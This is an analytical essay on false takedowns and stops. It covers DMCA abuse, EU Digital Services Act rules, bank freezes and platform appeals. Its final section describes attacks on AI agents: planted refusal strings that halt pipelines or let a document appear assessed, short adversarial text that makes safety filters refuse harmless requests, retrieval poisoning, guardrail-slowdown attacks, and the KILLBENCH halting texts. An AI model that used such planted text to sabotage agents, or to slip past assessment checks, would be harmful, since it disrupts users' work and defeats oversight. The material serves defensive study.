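| Case | How it was decided | Money |
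|---|---|---|
| Online Policy Group v. Diebold, 2004 | Contested in court | $125,000 |
| YouTube v. Brady, 2019 | Settlement, with an apology | $25,000 |
| Signal 23 v. Anthony, 2020 | Default judgment | $35,000 |
| Alper v. Day to Day Imports, 2021 | Trial | $396.95, before costs |
| Google v. Nguyen, 2024 | Default judgment | None |
| Doeman v. George, 2026 | Default judgment, recommended | About $19,000 |

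The Diebold figure may not strictly be a court award. Esquenet and Bulger (2015), in *Judge Awards Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case*, describe an October 2014 judgment for the company behind WordPress.com as the first award of money damages over a false takedown notice.

The Alper case shows why few victims sue. Two companies sold replacement stickers for car dashboards, and one repeatedly had the other's listing removed from Amazon, for 44 days in all. The judge found the first notices careless or reckless, which was not enough for liability. The sender was liable only for the last notice, because by then it knew Amazon had restored the listing three times but avoided finding out why. After three years, the judge awarded the victim $351.95 for five days of lost sales, plus three hours of work at $15 an hour.

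Even if the extortionist in the example were certain to pay a $396.95 penalty, they would still make a profit of almost $600. Legal costs deter better than damages. In the Doeman case, over a song removed from streaming services, the judge recommended only $360.63 for lost streams but $14,600 for lawyers' fees. The plaintiff had asked for about $120,000. Goldman, in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, thinks the recommended amount is probably uncollectible. Victims can also be ordered to pay costs, and his list of earlier cases includes one who had to pay the defence $91,000.

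Low awards make a penalty less likely (a lower q) as well as smaller, because a victim who can expect only a few hundred dollars after three years usually won't sue. Section 512(f) can make this worse by displacing claims under state law, such as interference with business, although an Illinois court let such claims proceed in 2024 without discussing displacement. Goldman concludes that victims would be better off without Section 512(f).

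Courts may be making it easier for victims to win. The Alper judgment relied on wilful blindness and survived an appeal, and the Illinois court accepted the same theory. In practice, the theory lets judges consider what a sender should have noticed. That would help against competitors with real addresses, but would do little against a sender who uses a made-up name.

### Google's lawsuit

Google is one of the few parties with enough money to pursue people who file false takedown requests. In November 2023 it sued two residents of Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, along with unnamed others. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023) reports Google's allegation that they used 65 Gmail accounts to file requests against more than 117,000 web addresses, in one case claiming to represent Amazon. They appeared to be connected with websites selling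 printed T-shirts, and most of their targets were competing shops. A video promoting the method advertised fake complaints as a way to reach the top place on Google in three minutes.

Google (2023) sued for damages and an order to stop. The men never appeared, and Google asked for no money when it requested a default judgment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred them from sending false notices, opening Google accounts, or using Google's services to promote their websites or harm others (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). Even a $25,000 fine would have come to about 21 cents for each address.

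TorrentFreak expected the case to have little effect on other scammers, in *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. In the summer of 2026, Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the problem had only grown since the lawsuit and that companies were now blackmailing websites over fake notices. This is an impression from people in the trade, and nobody knows how many notices there would have been without the case. But an order against two men who had already used 65 accounts gave other people little reason to stop.

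Lighter sanctions have sometimes worked on people who could be found. A young man known as Syenrai, once prominent among Instagram ban sellers, told ProPublica that he stopped after Meta sent him a cease-and-desist letter in 2021. After Meta sent one to a man ProPublica had linked to OBN, OBN announced that he was done with bans, but he kept advertising other Instagram services. Qibaa, the ban seller whom Meta later sued, ignored his letter. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a letter can stop a young man who saw banning as a game and fail against someone who makes a living from it.

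### Names and standing

An intermediary can instead decide whose reports it will act on, and penalize people who file false reports by withdrawing that privilege, without a lawsuit. Two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act use this approach.

Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in recognising illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works accurately and objectively. Platforms must deal with its notices first, though they still decide each one themselves. The organisation must publish a report on its notices at least once a year. If a platform tells the regulator that many of them were inaccurate or poorly supported, the regulator can suspend the status while it investigates and then revoke it.

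This raises both parts of the penalty, because the regulator knows who the flagger is, which makes q high, and the flagger has something to lose. Suppose the status is worth $100,000 a year to an anti-counterfeiting group. If the group received the extortionist's $990 for one corrupt notice, a 1% chance of losing the status for a year would make the notice unprofitable, since the expected loss is $1,000. The penalty is a weaker deterrent to an employee who takes the bribe personally, because the group bears the loss.

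Under Article 23, a platform must suspend the handling of notices from anyone else who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. It must consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the sender's intention. These conditions protect an honest person who is sometimes wrong, but also an attacker who needs only one report and then opens a new account. Platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose, but a low number could mean little abuse or poor detection, as with YouTube's count of abusive requests.

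How well suspension deters false reports therefore depends on how much it costs to come back. Suppose a platform ties each complainant to a verified identity, detects half of the false reports and bars the identity each time. If a replacement identity costs $200 on the black market, the expected loss is $100 per report, and the extortionist still makes $890. The replacement would have to cost $1,980 to deter him. Identity checks would do more to deter people who send thousands of reports for small gains. Critics in the search industry say Google does not check identities at all, and one recent notice gave an apparent address on an uninhabited island near Antarctica.

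The main evidence that requiring standing helps, though imperfect, is the gap in detected abuse between YouTube's open webform and its restricted tools. Requiring standing would not have helped in the Channel 781 case, because the television station was a real organisation with a real copyright and would have passed any identity check.

Some complainants may fear exposure more than a fine. An employee reporting an employer's fraudulent website, or a woman reporting a former partner's account, has reason to stay anonymous. The intermediary can check the name without revealing it to the target, which reduces the danger, but its staff may leak the name and courts can order its disclosure. The Digital Services Act partly accommodates the need for anonymity by exempting reports of child sexual abuse from its standard request for a name and email address.

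### Money put up beforehand

A deposit removes the need to find the attacker, because the intermediary already holds the money. American courts use something similar for preliminary injunctions, which can order a party to stop doing something before trial. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the party seeking the injunction to give security in an amount the judge considers proper. If the injunction turns out to have been wrong, the security covers the costs and damages of the party it stopped. The federal government is exempt, and judges have often set a small sum, or none, for claimants with little money.

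The television station in Massachusetts got a critic's channel taken down just before an election by sending copyright notices, without going before a judge or putting down a deposit. The judge in the Alper case found that the sender preferred notices partly because they were cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. This is only one judge's finding about one sender, but it is direct evidence that the low cost of a notice can influence the choice between a notice and a lawsuit.

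Suppose the intermediary keeps the deposit whenever it finds a report to be false, and that it eventually detects 80% of false reports. Deterring the extortionist then takes a deposit of $990 ÷ 0.8, or about $1,240. An honest complainant whom the intermediary wrongly disbelieves 5% of the time would lose $62 on average, but would first have to put up the full $1,240. Against an attacker who values the result at $50,000, the deposit would have to be about $18,700. Few honest people could pay that, but the attacker might be able to.

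MakerDAO, the organisation that created the digital currency Dai, charged more harshly for a stop. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could deposit tokens into an emergency shutdown mechanism, and once deposits reached a threshold, initially 50,000 MKR, anyone could halt the whole system. Nobody could withdraw the tokens, and triggering the shutdown destroyed them. The designers wanted a minority to be able to stop a hostile majority, or prevent attackers from exploiting a serious bug, without making a frivolous shutdown cheap.

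Destroying the deposit whether or not the alarm was justified avoids the need for a judge, but it costs honest holders as much as saboteurs. The other holders could later vote to replace the tokens, but people acting against a hostile majority could hardly expect that. At an assumed price of $500 per token, 50,000 MKR would cost $25 million. Someone who stood to make more than that from Dai's collapse could pay it and keep the whole gain. Honest holders would each lose their own tokens while everyone shared the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If nobody ever pulls such a trigger, the cost may have deterred only false alarms, or it may be high enough to deter a justified one too.

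The security required by a court goes to the wronged party, so even a rich attacker who forfeits it pays for some of the damage. That makes it a better model for a complaint system than MakerDAO's deposit. But a judge sets the amount and decides whether the stop was wrong, and no web host can provide that kind of review for millions of notices. Neither example shows how a deposit would work with ordinary users.

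### Who stops reporting

A penalty for false reports can also deter honest ones. Someone who comes across a phishing page that has not harmed them might value reporting it at $20. If the penalty is $25,000, they should stay silent once the chance of being wrongly penalised exceeds 0.08%, or one in 1,250. The extortionist stays silent only if the chance of being penalised exceeds 4%. A penalty of that size therefore deters extortion without silencing honest complainants only if the intermediary is about fifty times as likely to penalise the extortionist as the honest complainant. A smaller penalty raises both thresholds but leaves their ratio much the same.

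Bystanders are easily deterred because they gain so little from reporting. Poor complainants might be deterred even more easily, since a penalty that an attacker treats as a business expense could cost them their home. Large companies with legal departments are the least affected, so heavy penalties would tend to leave them as the main complainants.

Section 512(f) can also be used against the people it ought to protect, because it applies to counter-notices. In March 2026 a California court let a claim proceed against a lawyer who had contested the removal of 17 videos, allegedly without watching them. Goldman points out that copyright owners send huge numbers of automated notices without looking at the works, and that under Rossi their ignorance doesn't make them liable. Someone who contests a removal must also accept the jurisdiction of a possibly distant court and risk a copyright lawsuit.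 Goldman found this stressful even as a law professor who was confident of his case, and thinks most people who understood the risks might sensibly give in, though nobody has measured how many do.

Present evidence supports relying more on reporters' standing than on fines, mainly because an intermediary can withdraw standing without finding a defendant abroad. Lawsuits remain useful against competitors with assets and a known address, particularly where courts accept wilful blindness as proof of knowledge and award legal costs. No comparable evidence supports requiring deposits in a mass complaint system, and based on the arithmetic, they would probably exclude honest people first.

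An intermediary can accept free, anonymous reports that only send a case to a reviewer, and require a verified name, a record of accurate reports or a deposit only from someone who wants an immediate stop. An extortionist then gains nothing from a free report unless a reviewer agrees with it, and a frightened employee can still raise the alarm. The drawback is delay, which matters most when the harm is already under way and the complainant cannot identify themselves.

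## How much is switched off, and for how long

A verified name or a good record makes a false stop less likely but doesn't rule it out. The damage it does depends on how much it halts and how long it lasts. A rough measure of the yearly harm to a target is:

harm = false stops per year × share of the target's activity halted × days until restoration

Suppose false stops take a shop's whole website offline six times a year. If each lasts 16 days, roughly the wait under American copyright law, the shop loses 96 days. If each lasts a week, it loses 42 days. If an on-call reviewer restores the site within four hours each time, the shop loses at most one day a year, even though the host's threshold for taking the site down is no higher and its mistakes are just as frequent.

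Raising the evidence threshold achieves less. If a host demanded enough evidence to prevent four of the six stops, the shop would still lose 32 days to the other two, at 16 days each, and the host would miss more real frauds. A low threshold can therefore be tolerable if stops are short or narrow.

Short stops also make extortion less profitable. Kristian Murphy, the music manager whom the ban seller OBN threatened, earned at least $15,000 a month from his account, or about $500 a day. A 16-day ban would have cost him $8,000, so he might have paid $3,500 to end it, but a four-hour ban would have cost him only about $83.

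The formula treats every hour as equally valuable, which is wrong for a news article on the eve of an election. It also takes the number of stops as given, but an attacker may file again after each restoration. Six four-hour stops add up to one day offline, but one every evening adds up to about two months a year. An intermediary that restores quickly therefore has to refuse a second stop on the same evidence.

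### The copyright counter-notice

Under American copyright law, a page's author can contest its removal by sending the host a sworn counter-notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the host must then wait at least 10 business days before restoring the page, and must restore it within 14, which usually means 14 to 20 calendar days. If the complainant sues within that time, the page stays down, according to the Digital Media Law Project, a legal guide for online publishers.

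The wait gives a copyright owner time to find a lawyer before the copies reappear, but a forger gets the same two weeks even if he has no intention of suing. A host that recognises a forgery within an hour may restore the page immediately, but it then loses the protection against the complainant that following the timetable would have given it.

The wait begins only when the author contests the removal. Most never do, so a mistaken removal may never be undone. Fiala and Husovec (2022) review earlier research in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* and report that authors often contest less than 1% of removals, although a clearly higher share of notices are mistaken. The rate varies, and uploaders contested 7.5% of the removals made through YouTube's public webform in late 2023.

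Suppose, with invented figures, that a host wrongly removes 100 pages and ten of the authors object. If their pages are restored after 16 days, those ten pages are offline for 160 days in total. The other 90 are offline for 32,850 days in the first year alone. Cutting the wait to four hours would reduce the total by less than half a percent. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Counter-Notice Does Not Fix Over-Removal of Online Speech* (2017) rejected the European Commission's assumption that counter-notices could correct the mistakes of automated filters. If a stop expired unless a reviewer confirmed it, that would help the 90 authors who did not object as well as the ten who did.

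### Korea's deadline for banks

Under a new rule, South Korean banks have five business days, normally a calendar week, to decide on an objection to a freeze. Asia Business Daily reports that a bank may take another five business days if it needs more documents, and three more after that. The full 13 business days come to 17 to 19 calendar days, so a holder whose papers are incomplete can wait about as long as an American author. To make this less likely, banks now ask for a common minimum set of documents in the main types of case. The regulator plans to extend the rule to other financial firms.

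After the simplified review for small deposits, the rule also requires the bank to promptly release everything except the disputed sum. If a shop has 10 million won in its account and a stranger plants 10,000 won, freezing the whole account for a week immobilises a thousand times as much money as freezing only the deposit. With only the deposit frozen, the extortionist has almost no leverage over the shop.

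But the bank releases the money only after the review, so the holder still loses access to the whole account for the first days, and someone like Lee Hyun-mi cannot buy groceries. Banks could freeze only the disputed deposit at first and extend the freeze if they found other signs of fraud. That would be riskier when the holder is a real fraudster, because the rest of the balance may be other victims' money and could be gone within minutes.

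### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest a decision free of charge for at least six months. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay, though the article sets no deadline in days. Platforms may not leave complaints entirely to software. People whose reports were rejected can also complain, so the procedure covers missed stops as well as false ones. Small companies are generally exempt.

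Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body should normally decide within 90 days and may take up to 180 in very complex cases. A false stop that lasts 90 days harms the target nearly as much as the six copyright stops in the example above.

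The European Commission reports that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. Users who go this far probably have the best cases, so the figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. The bodies cannot force platforms to comply, though the 2020 draft of the Digital Services Act would have made their decisions binding. Fiala and Husovec had already tested a similar scheme in a laboratory to see whether outside settlement reduces false stops.

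### A laboratory test of outside settlement

Fiala and Husovec recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2018 and 2019. The students played in pairs, one as a platform and the other as an author, although the instructions used neither word. The platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and half of the mazes did. "Yes" stood for removing the author's content and "no" for keeping it. The author had 30 seconds to study the maze.

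Each player began a round with 10 tokens. A removal cost the author 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct, and cost the platform nothing. After every five rounds, the platform risked losing everything it had earned in them, and each piece of content it had wrongly kept raised that risk by ten percentage points. The author could spend 2 tokens on a counter-notice, which had a 25% chance of taking effect. If it did, the platform lost a token unless it changed its decision.

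All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. For the next 15, about half of them could also pay 5 tokens to appeal a failed counter-notice to an outside body, which was a program that always had the right answer. An author who won got the removal reversed and received 8 tokens, and the platform had to pay.

The table compares the two groups in the last 15 rounds.

| Result | Counter-notice only | With outside body |
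|---|---|---|
| First decisions that wrongly removed content | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly kept content | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that the author contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

Without the outside body, the platforms' share of wrong decisions rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, because they learned that removal was safe. Authors learned that objecting was useless, and their counter-notices fell from 65 to 44. Authors with access to the outside body used it in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 of those.

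The platforms' wrong first decisions fell only from 42% to 37%. That fall was not statistically significant, and part of it came from swapping wrongful removals for wrongly kept content. The platforms became more accurate on easy mazes, with 74% correct against 61%, but not on hard ones. Most of the gain came from the outside body's rulings, which reduced wrong outcomes from 36% to 25%.

That 11-point gain depends on the outside body always being right. If it had been right only 90% of the time and authors had complained as before, it would have corrected about 52 of the 58 mistakes and wrongly overturned about 3 of the other 32 decisions, for a gain of about 9 points. At 70% accuracy, the gain would have been about 6 points. Outside settlement could therefore still help if the body sometimes errs, but less than the headline result suggests.

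The game also did not account for delay, so an author who won got back the full value of the content. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that news may lose its earning power if it is not restored promptly. Their result supports making wrongful removal expensive for the intermediary, but it does not show that a ruling after 90 days makes up for the loss.

### Forty-eight hours to remove, no deadline to restore

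The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and identical copies within 48 hours (Inside Privacy, *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules, and the penalty for a violation can reach $53,088 (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

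This Act gives hosts a stronger incentive to remove content than copyright law does. For the host in the earlier example, whose page earns $5 a year, keeping a reported image is profitable only if the chance of a full penalty is below about one in 10,600. According to an article in the National Law Review, the platform is protected for a removal even if the image turns out to be lawful. Critics object that the Act gives the uploader no counter-notice or other right of appeal. A false stop can then last as long as the platform chooses and cover every copy of the image the platform finds.

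Supporters reply that victims need images taken down quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, the bill's sponsor, often cited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose family spent months trying to get fake nude pictures of her removed from Snapchat. The sponsors have a strong case against copying the copyright procedure. If an uploader could restore an image unless the victim sued within two weeks, many victims would have to choose between a lawsuit and renewed exposure. But the Act could have required platforms to review an uploader's objection while the image stayed down. That would protect victims during the review and give someone who had posted a lawful news photograph a way to get it back.

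The FTC has moved quickly. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency sent letters to at least 15 companies on 11 May, opened a complaints website on 19 May, and the next day warned a dozen companies that appeared not to comply, without making a formal finding. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests for violations of the Act.

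We can learn little about abuse from this activity. The FTC (2026) describes the website as a place to report platforms that ignored a valid request or have no process for making one. The FTC does not invite complaints there about wrongful removals, so the reports it collects will mostly be about missed stops. Even a high rate of false requests could go unnoticed unless platforms count them.

### One page and a whole domain

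In December 2024 itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, went offline because of one page. A user had made a fan page for Funko Fusion, a game based on the toy company Funko's figures. BrandShield, which polices brands for Funko with AI software, reported the page to both itch.io's web host and its registrar, the company that registered its domain name. In Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024), the site's founder, Leaf Corcoran, says he removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. He says the host closed the case, but the registrar did not answer, and some days later its system disabled the whole domain.

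Funko and BrandShield said they had asked only for the page to be removed, and blamed the registrar. Corcoran blamed BrandShield for reporting "fraud and phishing" over what looked like a trademark matter, probably to get faster action. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* agrees that neither label seemed to fit. Both explanations may be partly right, since a phishing report gives a registrar more reason to hurry, but the registrar still acted after the page was gone.

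A registrar controls a site's name but not its pages, so it can stop one page only by disabling the name for the whole site. Techdirt notes that people could still reach itch.io after its name was disabled by typing its numerical address, which few would know. A complainant who wants to block as much as possible therefore has reason to choose the intermediary whose action would disable the most. A registrar can limit these shutdowns by passing complaints about single pages to the host and acting only if the host refuses.

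Itch.io was down for several hours, according to GamesHub's *Itch.io back online after alleged Funko-inspired takedown*. Corcoran got no reply from the registrar's support address that evening and complained on social media instead. A less popular site might have stayed offline much longer.

### One notice and 8,100 repositories

The wording of a complaint can also widen a stop. On 31 March 2026 an engineer noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) puts the leak at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, where programmers keep projects in "repositories". Another user's copy of a repository is called a fork, and GitHub links the original and its forks in a network.

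Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice naming one repository with the leaked code and nearly 100 forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica reported that GitHub did so because Anthropic had alleged that "all or most" of the forks infringed as much as the original. The fork network included Anthropic's own public repository, so many of the forks were legitimate copies of material the company had chosen to share. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer whose fork contained no leaked code, only his edit to another file.

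Anthropic said it had not intended to remove so much and withdrew most of the notice. According to the French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, the company cut it back to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the removal an abuse of copyright law. It appears to have been a careless false stop, since nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to remove legitimate copies, but someone who did want to could have used the same wording in a notice.

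GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* had announced that GitHub would disable only the forks that a notice named. GitHub now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the complainant alleges that all or most of them infringe. A complainant can therefore get more repositories disabled with one unproven allegation when the network is larger.

In November 2026, GitHub applied the exception much more widely. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a notice that listed four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a gaming app. GitHub acted against 102,000 repositories in response, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. This may have been justified, because the program's instructions told users to make their own fork. GitHub also contacted some or all of the owners beforehand. The main developer deleted the four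 files and his repository stayed online, but at least some older forks were still disabled afterwards.

Checking a few forks at random would usually show whether most of a network holds the disputed material. Anthropic's narrowed notice covered only about 1% of the 8,100 repositories. Others may also have held the leaked code, but even if half of them did, there is only about a 3% chance that five randomly chosen forks would all contain it. If most of the Wand-Enhancer forks did hold the disputed files, the same check would have supported the wider removal. The complainant should not choose the sample, because they could pick five forks that contain the disputed material.

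### Exempting important targets in advance

An intermediary can also make it harder to stop the targets whose loss would do the most damage. Meta did this with its cross-check programme. When its systems found that a post by a listed politician, celebrity, news organisation or business partner broke the rules, the post went to further human review and usually stayed up in the meantime. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

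The protection also shielded accounts that had broken the rules. The Journal reported that in 2019 a famous footballer posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Meta removed them. In a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, found that the programme's extra review took more than five days on average, and that Meta seemed to have designed the programme more around its business interests than around human rights. It also criticised Meta for not measuring whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

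Most people who see a post by someone with millions of followers see it in the first hours, well before a five-day review ends. Cross-check therefore reduced false stops for famous users but increased missed stops on posts with very large audiences. The Board recommended that Meta hide the most harmful posts during review, publish the criteria for inclusion in the program, and give priority to users whose speech matters for human rights. Meta accepted most of the recommendations, at least in part.

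A list made in advance also misses many of the people attackers target. A politician may take an interest in a small investigative outlet such as Monitori only when it publishes a story about him, and by then it may be too late for the outlet to apply. Places on a list are also valuable. Idriss Qibaa was already charging $750 a year for a supposed place on one, and a real list gives sellers like him a reason to bribe whoever maintains it.

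Registering a target in advance can change how an intermediary stops it without exempting it from being stopped. A registrar could mark domains that host many unrelated users' pages and require an employee to reach the owner before disabling one, with a time limit in case the owner doesn't answer. In itch.io's case, the registrar would only have needed to read Corcoran's reply.

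## Stop triggers in AI products that outsiders can set off

An outsider who wants to take a website offline has to persuade a host or registrar to act. Stopping an AI agent can be easier, because agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and some text makes the model stop answering. Researchers have measured how well planting such text works. Outsiders can also report the add-ons that agents use, and they may be able to trip automatic cutoffs based on how often an agent runs. Published rules show how outsiders could abuse these reports and cutoffs, but documented cases are lacking.

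### Test strings that end a response

Some model providers run classifiers that check a response as the model writes it and cut it off if it seems to break the provider's rules. Developers need to test how their products handle such a refusal, preferably without requesting forbidden content. In September 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore included a reserved test string, a fixed sequence of characters that triggered a refusal. Antivirus companies have a similar convention, a harmless file that their scanners flag on purpose.

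The test string worked whether a developer typed it or a stranger had left it in a document. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik gives the example of an automated assessor that reads a design document and then decides which checks to run. If the document's author hides the string in a comment or footer, the response ends before any check runs. The record can look like a normal finish, so a document that would have failed may appear to have been assessed.

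One planted string can also cause a lasting stop. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an outsider might put it, including web forms, support tickets, error logs and shared chats. If an application stores the conversation and resends it to the model with each new message, every later reply fails until somebody deletes the string. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a blog presented as an AI agent's own, reports an attack of this kind. It says somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, which anyone with an account can edit, and every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped. The account is uncorroborated, but the mechanism matches Frichette's description.

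Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, and the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* does not include the string. Ordinary refusals still have some of the same effects. When a classifier refuses an agent's turn, the turn ends, the session goes idle, and further attempts fail until the developer removes the offending text. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so an operator who watches only the error rate will not see it. An attacker can try to cause a refusal with text that looks dangerous, though Olejnik notes that this is less predictable than using a reserved string.

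Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model. The retried request still contains the planted text, so this shortens a false stop only if the text doesn't stop the second model too. Olejnik would filter out reserved strings before they reach the model and mark any interrupted assessment as incomplete, so that hiding a string in a document no longer helps its author pass.

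### False alarms in safety filters

Attackers have already tried to set off ordinary refusals in AI products. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a malicious script containing a useless comment about nuclear weapons, apparently meant to make an AI scanner stop analysing the rest of the script.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how short and harmless-looking such text can be. They started with an openly harmful request, then repeatedly replaced and deleted parts of it, keeping versions that were short, did not look dangerous and still set off the filter. They then added this text to harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The table shows the results when the text came at the end of each request. Llama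 Guard 3 is a filter with public parameters, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models whose parameters are not public.

| Target | How the researchers developed the text | Average length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Using its parameters | 40 characters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Using only its answers | 12 characters | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Using only its answers | 14 characters | 52.7% |
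| GPT-4o | Using only its answers | 16 characters | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Against Llama Guard 3, then reused | 40 characters | 0.7% |

GPT-4o resisted far better than the filter, and newer models may do better still. But an agent makes many requests per task. If each request has an independent 15.5% chance of being refused and any refusal ends the task, an agent that makes ten requests has an 81% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.845¹⁰). The true figure could be lower, because a request's chance of refusal depends on its content and a well-built agent would recover from some refusals.

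Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences. Both weakened the attack, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests that contained no planted text.

Their attacker needs more access than someone who can only publish a web page. He has to change the template that the victim's software puts around every request, for instance by exploiting a bug or tricking the victim into installing a bad template. Somebody with that access could often crash the software instead, although a run of refusals is harder to recognise as an attack than a crash.

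*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a planted document. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. A harmful request in one document may have no effect, because the model can ignore it and answer from the others. The attacker therefore adds an opening that makes the search select the document and an ending that shifts the model's attention from the user's question to the harmful request. The model then refuses to answer. The attacker chooses the questions in advance, so he could in principle suppress answers about one product or politician while the system seems to work normally for other questions.

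Planted text can also slow an agent down without causing a false alarm. Many agents have a guardrail, a second model that checks what the agent is about to do. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that text imitating the guardrail's own format for analysing risks can make it reason at extreme length. Guardrails tested alone used 13 to 63 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and delays in complete systems grew by a factor of up to 148. Where several agents share a guardrail, one poisoned document can delay them all. If the guardrail runs out of time, the operator must either let the agent proceed, which lets the attacker bypass the safety check, or block it, which is a false stop.

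### The same text as a defence

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether website owners can stop harmful agents by putting text on their pages. The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, and placed a halting text on the second page each agent visited. They compared a direct order to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string optimised against another model, and AutoGuard.

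AutoGuard is a text found by automatic search. One language model proposes candidates, agents with harmful assignments read them, and another model scores whether the agents stopped. A selection algorithm picks the candidate that works best across several models and kinds of attack. The search favours text that leads the agent's model to conclude that its assignment is illegitimate, whereas the direct order only tells it to stop.

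Of the runs that reached it, AutoGuard halted 47.1% before the agent took any harmful action, averaged over all the models and set-ups. The direct order halted 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. AutoGuard's best single result was 98%.

The researchers then showed the same texts to agents doing 250 ordinary tasks. They tested only GPT-5.2 this way, so the table gives its results for both kinds of agent.

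| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Direct order to stop | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |

Suppose 10,000 agents visit a site that uses AutoGuard, and 1% of them are malicious. On these figures, AutoGuard's text would halt about 50 of the 100 malicious agents and cause about 5,600 of the 9,900 honest ones to fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed, or about 112 failed tasks for each malicious agent stopped. AutoGuard would stop more malicious agents than honest ones only if more than 53% of the visiting agents were malicious. The real ratio may be worse, because GPT-5.2 abandoned about 62% of the harmful assignments even without the text, so some of the halted runs might have ended anyway.

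A saboteur would set off a stop trigger in order to disrupt ordinary tasks. A shop owner who wants to drive customers' shopping agents away from a competitor could post a review on the competitor's site containing an order to stop. This would be like planting evidence, since the site's owner might have put the same kind of text on the page. KILLBENCH did not test text posted by visitors, and the attack might fail if the site strips out hidden text or agents give less weight to reviews. But the agents in the benchmark could not verify who had written the text that stopped them.

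An operator can tell an agent beforehand to ignore such text. In a test with Grok-4.3, this instruction cut the share of harmful runs that AutoGuard halted from 71% to 31%. Operators of malicious agents have the strongest reason to give it, so the text may mainly stop agents whose operators never expected it. Honest operators could use the same instruction to protect their agents from saboteurs, but the agents would then disregard genuine notices from the site's owner.

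*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* suggests limiting the text to pages where harm is concentrated, such as payments and bulk downloads. Visitors can rarely write on those pages, so a saboteur's text would also be easier to tell apart from the site's own. For the longer run, it proposes an authenticated channel through which sites would state rules that agents must follow. A reviewer could not use that channel, so it would address the sabotage problem directly, but it would do little against a malicious operator who builds an agent that ignores it.

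### Reporting an agent's add-ons

OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, has a public registry called ClawHub where people share "skills", which are sets of instructions and supporting files that give an agent new abilities. According to copies of ClawHub's documentation, any signed-in user can report a skill if they state a reason, and the registry hides a skill by default once more than three users have reported it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* doesn't specify how many reports are needed, so the rule may have changed.

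If the count still applies, four accounts can hide a competitor's skill. The documentation also limits each user to 20 active reports, so those four accounts could hide up to 20 skills at a time, and hiding 100 would take 20 accounts. The limit makes a mass attack harder but doesn't protect the author of a single skill. Publishing a skill requires a GitHub account at least a week old, but the documentation mentions no such wait for reporting one. Popular skills could also reach a fixed count without any attack, as popular posts on social networks can.

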